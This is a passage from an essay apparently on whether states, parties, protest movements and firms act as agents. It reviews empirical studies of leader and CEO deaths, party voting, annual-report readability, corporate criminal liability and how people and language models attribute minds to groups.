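Most changes of leader are poor evidence of how much leaders matter. Voters and generals tend to remove leaders when things are going badly, so policy or economic growth may change afterwards for reasons unrelated to the successor. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy.

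They found 77 such deaths between the end of the Second World War and 2000, of which 57 had enough economic data around them. For each one, they compared average growth in the years before and after. They did not expect growth to rise on average, because a successor is as likely to be worse as better. They asked whether growth changed *by more*, in either direction, than it usually does over a similar period. If q is a leader's effect on annual growth, the change at a death is

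q(successor) − q(predecessor) + noise

If leaders make no difference, only the noise remains. If leaders' effects have a standard deviation of σ and successors are unrelated to predecessors, the difference between two leaders' effects has a standard deviation of σ√2.

Growth changed by more than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimated σ at about 1.5 percentage points a year, so replacing one leader with an unrelated one would typically shift annual growth by about 2.1 points. In China, for example, growth rose markedly after Mao Zedong died in 1976. The effect came from autocracies, with no detectable effect in democracies, and was strongest where leaders faced few constraints from institutions such as a legislature or rival parties.

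This suggests that a predictor should keep a separate variable for the leader of an autocracy with weak institutions, and predict a break in the state's behavior when that leader leaves. For a democracy, it can more safely keep using one set of variables for the state when the leader changes. Likewise, in the simulated countries, modeling each country as one agent worked under median voting but failed when a lottery chose a dictator.

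The finding for democracies gives only limited support to the idea of group agents. Growth could be stable after a leader's death because the state has lasting aims, because its rules leave the leader little room, or because voters had chosen a party and the party supplied the successor. Growth also depends on much besides policy, so a democratic leader could have a large effect on foreign policy without a visible effect on growth. Jones and Olken found that leaders directly affect some policies, especially monetary policy.

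In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since luck often decides the outcome. In Sarajevo, a first attacker's bomb bounced off the archduke's car, and Princip got his chance only because a driver took a wrong turn. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Jones and Olken found no comparable effect for democratic leaders. In autocracies, one person's death can change the political rules as well as the policies, and a predictor that treated the rules as fixed would fail to predict such a change.

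### Do parties vote, or do their members?

Reporters credit a party with a decision when they write that it blocked a bill or closed ranks behind its leader. Even when nearly all its members vote the same way, they may do so because they agree with the party, as the political scientist Keith Krehbiel pointed out in *Where's the Party?* (1993). People with similar opinions join the same party, and they would vote alike even if the party did nothing. Evidence that a party has influence must therefore show members voting differently from how they would have voted on their own opinions.

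Researchers cannot observe those opinions directly, so they usually estimate them from the votes. This makes the argument circular, because the estimates already include any effect of the party. If a party's leaders forced moderates into line, the party would look as if it had fewer moderates.

Snyder and Groseclose (2000), in *Estimating Party Influence in Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, found a way around this. Party leaders have little reason to put pressure on members when the result is not in doubt. The researchers therefore estimated each legislator's position from lopsided votes, in which more than 65 per cent of members were on the winning side. They then used these positions to explain close votes, with party membership as an extra variable:

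vote = a + b · position + c · party

If members vote only according to their opinions, c should be about zero. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1, party is 0 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans, and a, b and c are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 for some bill. A Democrat and a Republican who are both at 0.5 then have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 of voting for it. Their opinions appear to be the same, so the gap of 0.3 is the party's apparent influence.

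Snyder and Groseclose often found such gaps on close votes in the United States Congress from 1871 to 1998. The gaps were common on procedure, taxes, budgets and welfare, and rare on moral questions such as abortion. This pattern makes sense if parties press members when their reputation or control of the agenda is at stake and otherwise leave members free.

McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, objected that the method can find party influence where there is none. Lopsided votes give an imprecise picture of a member's opinions, especially when almost everyone votes the same way. Party membership then adds information about those opinions, which c picks up. If a noisy measure gives a Republican and a Democrat the same score of 0.5, the Republican is probably a little more conservative. Using a different method, the three found a much smaller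 role for party discipline.

Members who change parties provide another kind of evidence, since the person stays the same while the party changes. Nokken (2000), in *Dynamics of Congressional Loyalty*, found that members of Congress who switched parties changed how they voted. Their opinions may have changed first and caused the switch, but a sharp break in voting at the time of the switch is easier to explain by pressure from the new party, or the need to please new voters, than by a gradual change of mind.

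On balance, members' opinions explain most party voting, and the party probably adds something on certain issues. In the notation used earlier, *m* is not quite enough. These tests don't show whether the missing part is *g* or *r*. Leaders who hand out committee seats and campaign money could produce the whole effect, and so could a rule that members support their party on procedural votes.

### A movement that could not say what it wanted

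The yellow vests, a French protest movement named after the safety vests that drivers must carry, began in November 2018 without the leaders, conferences and manifestos that parties have. On 17 November, hundreds of thousands of people blocked roads and roundabouts, mainly in protest at a planned rise in fuel tax. An online petition and Facebook groups had spread the call to protest, which no organisation had voted for.

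If the yellow vest movement had been an agent that wanted to stop the fuel tax increase, it should have declared victory in early December 2018. The French government suspended the increase on 4 December and dropped it the next day. But the interior ministry counted about 136,000 protesters on 8 December, the same number as a week before. The count fell to about 66,000 on 15 December, after President Macron had also promised measures to raise the incomes of low-paid workers. Some people presumably stopped protesting because they were satisfied, though cold weather and a terrorist attack in Strasbourg may have kept others away.

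The records give no reason to prefer any one broader version of the single aim, such as a better standard of living or the president's resignation. A list of about forty demands that circulated in late November ranged from homelessness and pensions to the minimum wage. In December many protesters began demanding referendums that citizens could start themselves. Each addition makes the supposed aim longer to describe and less useful for predicting what would end the protests.

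The government had the same difficulty because it needed someone to negotiate with. Eight people announced themselves as spokespeople in late November, but other protesters immediately disputed their right to speak for them. When the prime minister invited representatives to a meeting on 30 November, only two came, and one left almost at once because the meeting would not be broadcast live. A statement by any of them was good evidence of what that person wanted, but not of what the others would accept.

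Local circumstances better predicted some of the movement's behaviour. Boyer, Delemotte and colleagues (2020), in *Les déterminants de la mobilisation des Gilets jaunes*, found that blockades were more likely where people depended heavily on their cars. This supports an individual-level explanation, in which many people reacted separately to the same costs. Protesters then copied one another. They wore the vest, occupied the nearest roundabout and marched on Saturdays, and newcomers could learn these routines from television. A predictor could use the routines to forecast next Saturday's protests without identifying the movement's aims.

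Some participants tried to create the missing procedure. In January 2019 delegates from dozens of local groups met in the town of Commercy as an "assembly of assemblies" and agreed on a joint appeal. The assembly could form positions by a vote, so it had a better claim to be a group agent than the movement as a whole, but it had no authority over the groups that stayed away. Others formed lists of candidates for the European elections in May. Around three quarters of French people had supported the movement in some polls the previous November, but the lists that stood in its name together won less than 1 per cent of the vote.

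## Firms in filings and court records

Unlike the yellow vests, a listed company has people who are paid to speak for all of it. They write "we" throughout its annual report, typically in sentences like "We believe that our cash will be sufficient for the next twelve months." American filings often define "we" near the beginning as the company and its subsidiaries. This definition settles who is legally responsible for the sentence, but predicting it also depends on what produced it. As with the company that expected no material loss, this could be the company's own position, a finance director's private interest in the share price, or last year's wording.

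### One aim or many contracts

The simplest economic account treats a firm as a single decision-maker that maximizes profit. If the firm sells at price p, and making q units costs kq², its profit is pq − kq², which is highest at q = p/(2k). When the price rises by 10 per cent, output rises by 10 per cent, whoever is in charge. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) describes top managers in this account as perfect substitutes for one another. Two firms with similar technology and markets will make similar choices even if different people run them.

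Michael Jensen and William Meckling rejected this picture in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They called the corporation a legal fiction, an artificial construct that lets the law treat an organisation as an individual. In their view, the firm is only a set of contracts among managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and shareholders, who all want different things. Its behaviour is the balance these people reach, much as the price of wheat is the balance that buyers and sellers reach, so the firm has no more wants of its own than the wheat market does.

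Suppose a company jet would cost £1 million a year more than it saves, but is worth £300,000 a year to an executive personally. An executive who owns the whole company would bear the full cost and wouldn't buy the jet, but one who owns 20 per cent would bear only £200,000 a year and would buy it. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares or spend money on monitoring the executive. The contract theory therefore predicts that the purchase depends on who owns the shares and how closely they monitor managers, whereas a firm that maximised profit would never buy the jet.

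Gindis (2009) replies that the firm is a real entity that cannot be explained away, and that its legal status is one of the features that make it real. When a bank lends to a company, the company still owes the debt after everyone who signed for it has left. A predictor needs a variable for the borrower, but an entity can borrow without having aims, so this is a better argument for representing companies than for representing them as agents.

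A firm can behave as if it were maximising profit even if nobody in it is trying to. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that competition removes firms whose habits lose money. The survivors may look as if they had calculated the best output when they had inherited a routine that happened to work. A change in circumstances, such as a sudden rise in costs, would help to distinguish calculation from routine.

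### Managers who change firms

"It's about the guy at the top," said John Reed, the chief executive of Citicorp, in a remark that Bertrand and Schoar quote at the start of their paper. To test this idea, they followed just over 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two of about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999, staying at least three years in each. Managers who never moved were no use for this purpose, because nobody could separate their influence from the firm's. In simplified form, the model was

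policy = year effect + firm effect + β · circumstances + manager effect + noise

Suppose a firm usually makes one acquisition a year, but makes two a year under a certain manager. The manager then moves to a second firm, which usually makes none, and that firm starts making one a year. The manager effect is one extra acquisition a year at both firms.

Adding managers to the model raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average, after a penalty for the extra variables. The gain was about 11 points for acquisitions and for diversification, but only two for debt. The average firm made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 75th percentile added 0.44 a year, and one at the 25th removed 0.49. Some policies had little variation left to explain, such as capital spending, where the firm, the year and a few financial measures already accounted for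 91 per cent.

The pattern also held when managers changed firms. If a manager's first firm had carried one per cent more debt than expected, the second tended to carry about half a per cent more than expected. When Bertrand and Schoar treated each manager as having joined the second firm three years earlier, the relationship almost disappeared. This suggests that firms changed their policies only after the manager arrived.

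Boards do not choose managers at random, so Bertrand and Schoar don't claim to have measured what managers cause. Their statistics fit two explanations. A manager may impose a personal taste for acquisitions on a firm, or the board may have decided that the firm should grow by acquisition and looked for someone who was good at it. In the second case, the firm carries out its plan through the new manager's style, as defenders of group agents would expect.

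Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to separate these explanations by studying departures that boards had not chosen. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and examined chief executives who left because of death, ill health or, in some tests, ordinary retirement. The researchers found no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability afterwards. After other departures, policies changed more than usual, especially when the firm had a larger pool of candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues conclude that chief executives' styles probably affect policy, but that boards anticipate this when choosing a successor. They found no sign that managers carried a style from one employer to the next.

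They also argued that the standard statistical test for manager effects is unsuitable. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, show how badly it can mislead. They repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and generally got weaker results. Then they randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked, and these imaginary careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. One likely reason is that policies change slowly. If a firm borrows heavily for five years, any manager assigned to those years will seem to have a distinctive style. The penalty for extra variables is too small in such data because it counts five similar years as five independent observations.

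Later research still finds manager effects. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, again followed managers between firms and found that they help to explain a firm's exposure to market-wide risks. However, boards chose these managers too. A predictor should forecast policy changes after a new appointment, but the board's reasons for the appointment may be a better guide to those changes than the new manager's record at other firms.

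### When the chief executive dies

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023), the largest study of chief executives' deaths, identified 449 who died in office at listed American firms between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. In the four days around a sudden death, the firm's share price fell by about 1 per cent on average, too little to distinguish from chance. But in one case in ten the price fell by at least 13 per cent, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11 per cent.

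Share prices tended to fall when a young chief executive died suddenly and rise when an old one did. When the chief executive was also the founder, the price fell by an average of 5.9 per cent for those in the youngest third of chief executives and rose by 7 per cent for those in the oldest third. Small firms lost 6.7 per cent, while large ones gained 1.6 per cent. These initial reactions predicted later failures fairly well. Over the next three years, firms with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable firms, and those with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

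Jenter and colleagues looked at the spread of changes as well as the average, as Jones and Olken did with national leaders. Average profitability did not change, but the spread was unusually wide. Fee and colleagues had also looked for unusual variation and found none, but they had only 109 deaths and combined sudden deaths with those that followed an illness. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in performance after deaths that followed an illness, perhaps because the firm had time to prepare.

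The value of many firms therefore depends partly on who their chief executive is, but this doesn't show that the firm's aims are the chief executive's own. A share price can fall because a less able successor will pursue the same aims badly. Changes in policy are better evidence of a firm's aims than changes in profit. After chief executives died suddenly, sales growth, dividends and cash holdings changed more than usual, so at least some successors ran their firms differently.

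In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos suggest that individual managers should matter most in complex environments. They assume that managers have limited attention. In a complex environment, managers concentrate on what they already understand, so small differences in expertise become large differences in what their firms do. In a simpler environment, they direct their attention in ways that make up for those differences. If this is right, a predictor could use the same variables for a water company under several chief executives, but should track the individual chief executive at a firm entering three new markets at once.

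### Why bad years make hard reading

Filings are supposed to tell investors how the firm is doing, and the people who write them have reasons to control what investors notice. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, tested whether companies write less clearly when they have bad news. The study covered 55,719 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2004, and measured them with the Fog index:

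Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The score is roughly the number of years of education a reader needs. A report with 25 words per sentence and 23.5 per cent long words scores 19.4, the average. Editorials in the *Wall Street Journal* scored 15.2.

Reports from companies with lower earnings had slightly higher scores on the Fog index. An increase in earnings from zero to 11 per cent of assets corresponded to a drop of about 0.05 in the index. Reports from loss-making firms scored 0.16 higher than those from profitable firms. They were also about 20 per cent longer, after allowing for size, industry and other differences. Adding earnings to Li's model barely increased the share of variation in the index that it explained.

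Li found a more substantial connection with future profits. If a firm earns £10 million more than usual and its earnings have a persistence of 0.7, £7 million of the extra should recur next year. Among profitable firms, persistence was about 0.05 lower for those with fairly hard-to-read reports than for those with fairly clear ones, which would reduce the expected amount to £6.5 million. A hard-to-read report in a good year is therefore mild evidence that the higher profits won't last.

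A firm might make its reports hard to read to keep its share price high, so that it can raise money cheaply. But Li found no sign over the following four years that hard-to-read reports had misled the market. A firm that kept writing them without any benefit would be a rather poor agent, although it may also lose little by doing so.

There is better evidence for managers' private incentives. The link between fog and short-lived profits was stronger where executives held many unexercised stock options, whose value depends on the share price. One could still attribute the fog to the firm's aim, arguing that existing shareholders also benefit if bad news comes out late and that companies grant options to make managers want what shareholders want. The option result shows that incentives matter, but does not fully settle whether they are the managers' or the firm's.

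The third explanation is that drafters follow templates and write more when there is more to explain. Li notes that managers and attorneys usually write the report together. Mergers and volatile earnings made reports harder to read. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, told companies to use plain English in prospectuses. Annual reports became easier to read soon afterwards, mainly in the section where managers discuss results, but became harder to read again after 2002. When so many companies change at once, a rule is a more likely cause than thousands of separate changes of motive.

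However, pure copying does not fit the figures well. Fewer than half of the foggiest fifth of reports were still in that group a year later, so people were rewriting a good deal. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, weighs several explanations for Li's main results and examines one company's reports over three years. Unlike an index, that kind of reading can distinguish an old paragraph that the lawyers kept from a new one about a closed factory.

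Li also borrowed a test from psychology, where experiments had found that liars avoid the word "I" and words such as "except" and "but". Reports from firms with low earnings contained more self-references and more such words, the opposite of what one would expect if these firms were hiding something. But the experiments studied individuals who wrote their own statements, and a report with twenty authors may have no single liar whose habits would show in the text.

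### Writing for machines

Software now does much of the reading of company filings. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao and co-authors (2023) measured each company's machine readership by automatic downloads of its filings and the share of its investors equipped with AI. Companies with many machine readers produced filings that were easier for software to process and avoided language that software would score as negative.

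Cao and co-authors used two events as natural experiments and concluded that firms had changed their tone in response to machine readers. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and investors' software began to use it. In 2018 BERT, a language model that can score the tone of whole sentences, became available. Firms that needed outside finance and those with less risk of being sued responded more strongly.

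This is the kind of evidence needed under Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because the writers changed their wording when its effect changed, rather than reusing a fixed template. The importance of outside finance fits both a firm that wants cheap capital and a finance director who will lose the job if the next share issue fails. Lawyers and investor-relations advisers may have spread the new wording from client to client. The weaker response under a threat of lawsuits suggests that legal caution limits what managers can do.

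Researchers could distinguish between these explanations using records they already have. If the advisers are responsible, clients of the same law firm should drop the same words in the same year. If managers' private incentives are responsible, the change should be larger just before executives sell shares. If the aim is the firm's own, the practice should continue after both its executives and advisers change, and end when the firm no longer needs outside money.

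Companies have since begun using language models to draft some of their documents. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 537,413 corporate press releases and estimated that up to 24 per cent of their text came from language models by late 2024. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* reports a lower estimate of up to 4.5 per cent of new text across several types of disclosure in 2024.

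Companies have long filled their risk disclosures with standard warnings. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than five million sentences from American companies' risk disclosures between 2019 and 2024. AI-generated sentences became 38 per cent more common after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The more AI contributed to a disclosure, the less investors seemed to learn from it, even though the text was easier to read.

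A language model shared by thousands of companies can act as a common template for their writing. If forty banks begin to call their loan books "resilient" in the same quarter, a predictor might infer that all forty want to calm their depositors. It should also assign some probability to all forty having used the same drafting tool. In that case, the hidden cause would be software that none of the banks owns, and one variable for the software would explain the word in fewer bits than forty variables for the banks' intentions.

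Readers use language models as well. *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 100 institutional investors, in which 16 per cent used AI all the time to analyse transcripts of earnings calls and another 45 per cent used it less often. In Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*, the University of Chicago researcher Bradford Levy describes a class exercise in which students try to get a better response from an AI reader by reordering the paragraphs of a company's disclosure without rewriting them. Some models give less weight to the middle of a document, so the order alone can change their assessment.

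A company could tailor its filings to machine readers without making a false statement, and a predictor that checked only whether the company's claims were true would miss the strategy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes an attempt to detect such tailoring. ChatGPT and Gemini scored 80 management discussions from 20 large American firms on a scale of 0 to 5 for how far the text seemed to be written for machines. Because the sample covers so few firms and language models did the scoring, the scores are better for finding passages worth checking than for establishing intent.

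Costello, Levy and Nikolaev (2024), in *Uncovering Information*, offer a way to set templates aside. They train language models on financial text up to a fixed date and tailor them to each firm, so that the models approximate what investors already expect the firm to write. The surprise in a new sentence can be measured in bits, like the length of a description:

surprise = −log₂ P(sentence | what investors already knew)

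If a firm's last nine annual reports have all said "We believe that our cash will be sufficient", the sentence carries few bits of information in the tenth. Its omission may carry many, and a predictor should use its hidden causes to explain that omission.

### Whose mind is the company's?

Court records seem to improve on strategic prose by offering an official finding about what a company knew or intended. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. A company has no brain, so each legal system needs a rule for deciding whose state of mind counts.

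American federal courts mostly use **vicarious liability**, under which a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this approach in 1909, in a case about a railway whose traffic managers had given illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The rule explains a company's guilt through the acts of individuals and uses job descriptions to determine which individuals count.

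A court can convict a company for something an employee did against instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1972, hotels in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favour suppliers who helped pay for attracting conventions to the city. Hilton's purchasing agent threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business. His superiors had told him not to take part in the boycott, and he testified that he had acted out of personal anger at the supplier's representative. The court upheld Hilton's conviction. A predictor that inferred from the conviction that Hilton wanted to punish the supplier would be wrong, because the company's policy was not to take part.

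English courts took a narrower view. Under the **identification doctrine**, a company commits a crime that requires a guilty mind only if someone who represents its "directing mind and will" committed it. The leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). A poster in a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price. An assistant refilled the shelf with full-price packets, the store manager failed to notice, and the shop charged a customer the full price. The House of Lords accepted Tesco's defence that it had taken proper care and that the fault lay with "another person". The judges held that a store manager in a company with hundreds of shops was not part of its directing mind, so he counted as another person.

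This rule also explains corporate crime by individuals, but which individuals count depends on their rank. Mondaq's *Significant broadening of UK corporate criminal liability* notes that the rule made convictions hard to secure in large organisations where many people share decisions. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry blamed failures at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not prove that any one senior person was guilty. It would have been much easier to convict an owner who ran a single boat.

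Parliament has now widened the rule twice. Since December 2023 a company has been liable for economic crimes that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all offences from 29 June 2026. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a senior manager as anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. The old doctrine remains in force. SMB's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026) warns that the new test will be harder to apply than it sounds. The test probably covers a regional director but not the manager of one supermarket among hundreds.

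The change can mislead anyone who learns about companies from verdicts. British courts may soon convict many more companies of intentional crimes, although the companies are behaving as they did before. A predictor without a variable for the law would have to attribute the extra convictions to British firms becoming more criminal in the summer of 2026.

### What a bank knew when none of its tellers did

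A third, broader approach is to add up what different employees know. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions. Each time he handed a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above that amount, but the bank filed no reports at the time. Failing to report was a crime only if the bank knew of the duty and wilfully ignored it.

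In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the bank argued that no employee had both the necessary knowledge and a guilty intent. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew within their jobs. If three employees between them knew the whole reporting rule, the bank knew it too. The jury convicted the bank, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1987. The court reasoned that companies divide up their operations and should not escape liability by dividing up knowledge as well. It also held that the jury could find wilfulness in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

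This **collective-knowledge doctrine** gives a company a state of mind that no member need have. That looks like group agency, but in List's definition an agent acts on its representations, and the knowledge the doctrine assigns need not guide anything the company does. If a clerk in a bank's compliance office knows the rule, a teller knows about the cheques, and they never speak, no one in the bank concludes that a report is due. The court draws that conclusion for the bank afterwards. If the bank were a single agent that knew the rule and the facts and wanted to obey, it would file the report. A predictor that accounts for how the bank divides its work would correctly expect it not to, so the role-based explanation forecasts better even where the legal language is collective.

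Later American courts have been wary of the doctrine. In 2004 a federal appeals court held in *Southland v. INSpire* that a claim of securities fraud must rest on the state of mind of particular officials who made or approved the statement. In 2010 another appeals court refused, in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, to let the government prove that a company knowingly made a false claim by adding together what innocent employees knew. Some lawyers read the original case more narrowly, as being about a bank that deliberately avoided learning what it should have known.

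Their worry arises when a salesperson honestly tells a customer that a pump is safe, while an engineer in another city knows that it leaks but has never heard of the customer. The company made a false statement and knew that it was false, so it seems to have lied, even though neither employee did. Combining what the two employees knew does not turn their innocent intentions into an intent to deceive.

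Australian federal law comes closest to finding fault in the group itself. A prosecutor there can establish a company's fault by proving that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Culture here includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, so a court could rely on either a shared aim or a bad routine.

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Nearest explanation |
|---|---|---|
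| Vicarious liability | Any employee who acts within the job and partly for the company | Individuals |
| Identification doctrine | The few people who direct the company | Individuals, selected by rank |
| British rule since 2026 | Any senior manager with actual or apparent authority | Individuals, selected by a wider range of roles |
| Collective knowledge | All employees, added together | Group in form, divided roles in substance |
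| Corporate culture | Attitudes and practices across the company | Group or routines |

None of the rules uses Peter French's test, which is whether the company's decision structure turned its members' acts into a corporate decision, although a court may look at board minutes as evidence. Legislators and judges choose rules for other purposes, such as making companies supervise their staff or compensating victims. That is sensible, but it means a finding of corporate intent depends partly on which rule the court applied.

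Suppose, with invented figures, that a predictor starts with a 30 per cent probability that a case of price-fixing came from company policy rather than from employees acting on their own. Under vicarious liability, prosecutors might win 80 per cent of cases of the first kind and 70 per cent of the second. By Bayes' rule, a conviction then raises the probability of a company policy to only 33 per cent. Under the identification doctrine, they might win 50 per cent and 5 per cent of these cases respectively, and a conviction would raise it to 81 per cent. A guilty verdict can therefore be strong evidence of company policy in one country and very weak evidence in another. Even under the identification doctrine, it may reveal only the intentions of two directors.

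Many cases never reach a verdict because companies often settle. Their lawyers negotiate the agreed statement of facts line by line with prosecutors. Such a statement is another communication act with several authors, and the company may accept damaging wording in it to avoid losing a licence.

The exhibits in a court case are usually more informative than the finding. Courts can force a company to hand over emails, minutes and draft reports that no filing would contain, and lawyers can ask witnesses who struck out a clause. From this evidence, a predictor can estimate what the company's members wanted and how its rules combined their views. For evidence that the company has a goal of its own, the predictor should also look at what happens after the case, as with the firm that could no longer buy its rivals. For instance, the managers who replace convicted price-fixers may begin to share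 price lists through a trade association.

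## How people and language models represent groups

Judges, reporters and company lawyers write most of the records described so far, and they have their own ideas about what groups are. When a reporter writes that a ministry wants cheap bread, the sentence reflects both what the ministry does and how the reporter thinks about ministries. A system that learns from many such sentences will learn how reporters think about ministries but may learn little about the ministry itself.

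### The organisation that knows how to build a shuttle

In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) investigated whether "the company believes" is just shorthand for what its members believe. They gave eight short stories to 116 students and faculty at Yale. In one story, a large organisation has to build a space shuttle. Some members write the software, others build the exterior and others handle the fuel, but nobody works on every part. In another, a community association has to choose music for an event. Some want punk and can't stand classical music, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock.

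Some participants rated, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes), whether the group itself knew how to build a shuttle or preferred classic rock. Others rated whether any member did, and the rest rated whether each member did. Participants agreed much more with the statements about the group than with those about its members, and their average rating for the group was clearly above the scale's midpoint.

Four of the stories worked the other way round. In one, the members of an organisation that fights the death penalty are all interested in American history before the Civil War, so they also form a historical society. Participants were much more willing to agree that the society's members want to fight the death penalty than that the society itself does. Strohmaier's two committees with the same five members raise a similar problem, and people seem to have little trouble telling such groups apart.

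Different participants rated the groups and the members, so the experiment compares averages and doesn't show that any one person held both views. "Prefer" may also have two senses, as Ludwig argues "find" does. Someone who agrees that the association prefers classic rock may mean only that it chose classic rock by its usual procedure. The results are good evidence that people don't reduce statements about a group to statements about its members, but weaker evidence that they imagine a group mind.

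In a second experiment, the researchers scanned the brains of 19 people as they read sentences about a man, a company or neither. One version said that George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down, another that United Food Corp. was sure of it, and a third that the statistics showed it. The researchers looked at three brain regions that are usually more active when people think about others' minds. All three responded more to the sentences about the man and the company than to those about the statistics. None responded significantly differently to the man and the company.

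The researchers also found no difference when participants predicted behaviour without seeing words such as "thinks" or "wants". One question was whether Hailwood, or the company, would recall contaminated asparagus or cover the matter up. In this task, however, the region most closely associated with beliefs was no more active than at rest for either the man or the company. With only 19 people, the scans could also have missed a small difference. Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been thinking about the company's employees, although the sentences mentioned none.

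### More mind in the group, less in its members

Two other psychologists found that the more mind people see in a group, the less they tend to see in its members. They asked 24 people to rate 20 groups, from jazz players to the US Marine Corps, on how much the group had a mind of its own and how much its average member did. Across the groups, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.60. With 18 new raters and 20 different groups, it was −0.71. Groups that seemed to have more mind also seemed more cohesive, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.91.

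The psychologists varied the descriptions of student clubs to test whether cohesion causes the difference. Some participants read that everyone in a drama club was from Ypsilanti, Michigan, and lived in the same house. Others read that the members came from around the world and lived all over the city. On average, participants rated the group mind of close-knit clubs at 4.48 out of 7, and that of loose ones at 3.15. They rated the mind of the average member at 5.43 in close-knit clubs and 6.05 in loose ones. The pattern also held for animated fish. When a group swam in a coordinated way, people saw more mind in the group and much less in each fish.

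The descriptions contained nothing about how the clubs made decisions. By List's definition, a club is an agent if it has beliefs and aims and can act on them, and its members' home town is at best weak evidence of that. A predictor that copied people's habits could therefore overestimate the agency of a close-knit protest group and underestimate that of a company whose board meets by video from six countries. Reporters with the same habits might also name fewer individuals when writing about an army than when writing about jazz. The missing names would then make a group-level explanation of the army look better than it is.

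People also think about groups in terms of roles, though children take years to learn to do this. Noyes and colleagues told children about an island where people called Cauters decide how to punish rule-breakers. The islanders then decide that other people are the Cauters. Four- and five-year-olds thought that a former Cauter could still set punishments, just as a former builder can still build. Eight- and nine-year-olds understood that setting punishments requires the islanders' recognition, while building doesn't. Adults who write about courts and ministries will have both ways of thinking, and a predictor could learn either from their texts.

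### What the ministry wants and what writers think it wants

Suppose a hundred newspaper articles state that a ministry wants cheap bread. The ministry may really pursue cheap bread, and reporters may have noticed. Or the reporters may all have attended the same briefing and believed what they heard. Once a model represents the reporters' belief, the ministry's aim doesn't help it predict what they write about that aim:

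P(article | reporters' belief, ministry's aim) = P(article | reporters' belief)

A language model trained to predict these articles benefits directly from representing "the writer thinks the ministry wants cheap bread". Representing "the ministry wants cheap bread" is indirectly useful, because the ministry's aim helps explain how the reporters came to their belief and predict what the ministry will do next, which reporters will also write about. The model would still have to infer that aim if the articles were stored as communication acts.

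The two representations lead to different predictions only when reporters are wrong, so nobody can tell them apart if reporters are always right. If bread becomes cheap and the ministry starts buying up grain to raise the price, it may have been trying to protect farmers all along. A model that represented only the reporters' belief would not expect the ministry to buy grain.

Researchers can also change the writer to test whether a variable in the model represents the ministry's aim or the writer's view of it. The opposition's newspaper may attribute a different aim to the ministry, so a variable for the writer's view should change with the newspaper, while a variable for the ministry's aim should stay the same. Another test is to alter the variable inside the model. This should change the model's forecasts of what the ministry will do if the variable represents the ministry's aim, but only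 the commentary if it represents the writer's view.

Language models learn how people perceive politicians. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) used a language model to place US senators on an ideological scale. The resulting scores predicted how people perceived the senators' ideology better than DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure that political scientists calculate from votes. This makes the scores useful for studying public opinion, but a model that forecasts a senator's next vote must detect when the senator's reputation is misleading.

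Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses. One would expect this from systems that have learned how each side writes. But the experiment measured which side the models favoured, and a model could favour one side while representing both sides' aims correctly.

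### Positions on a map and on a political scale

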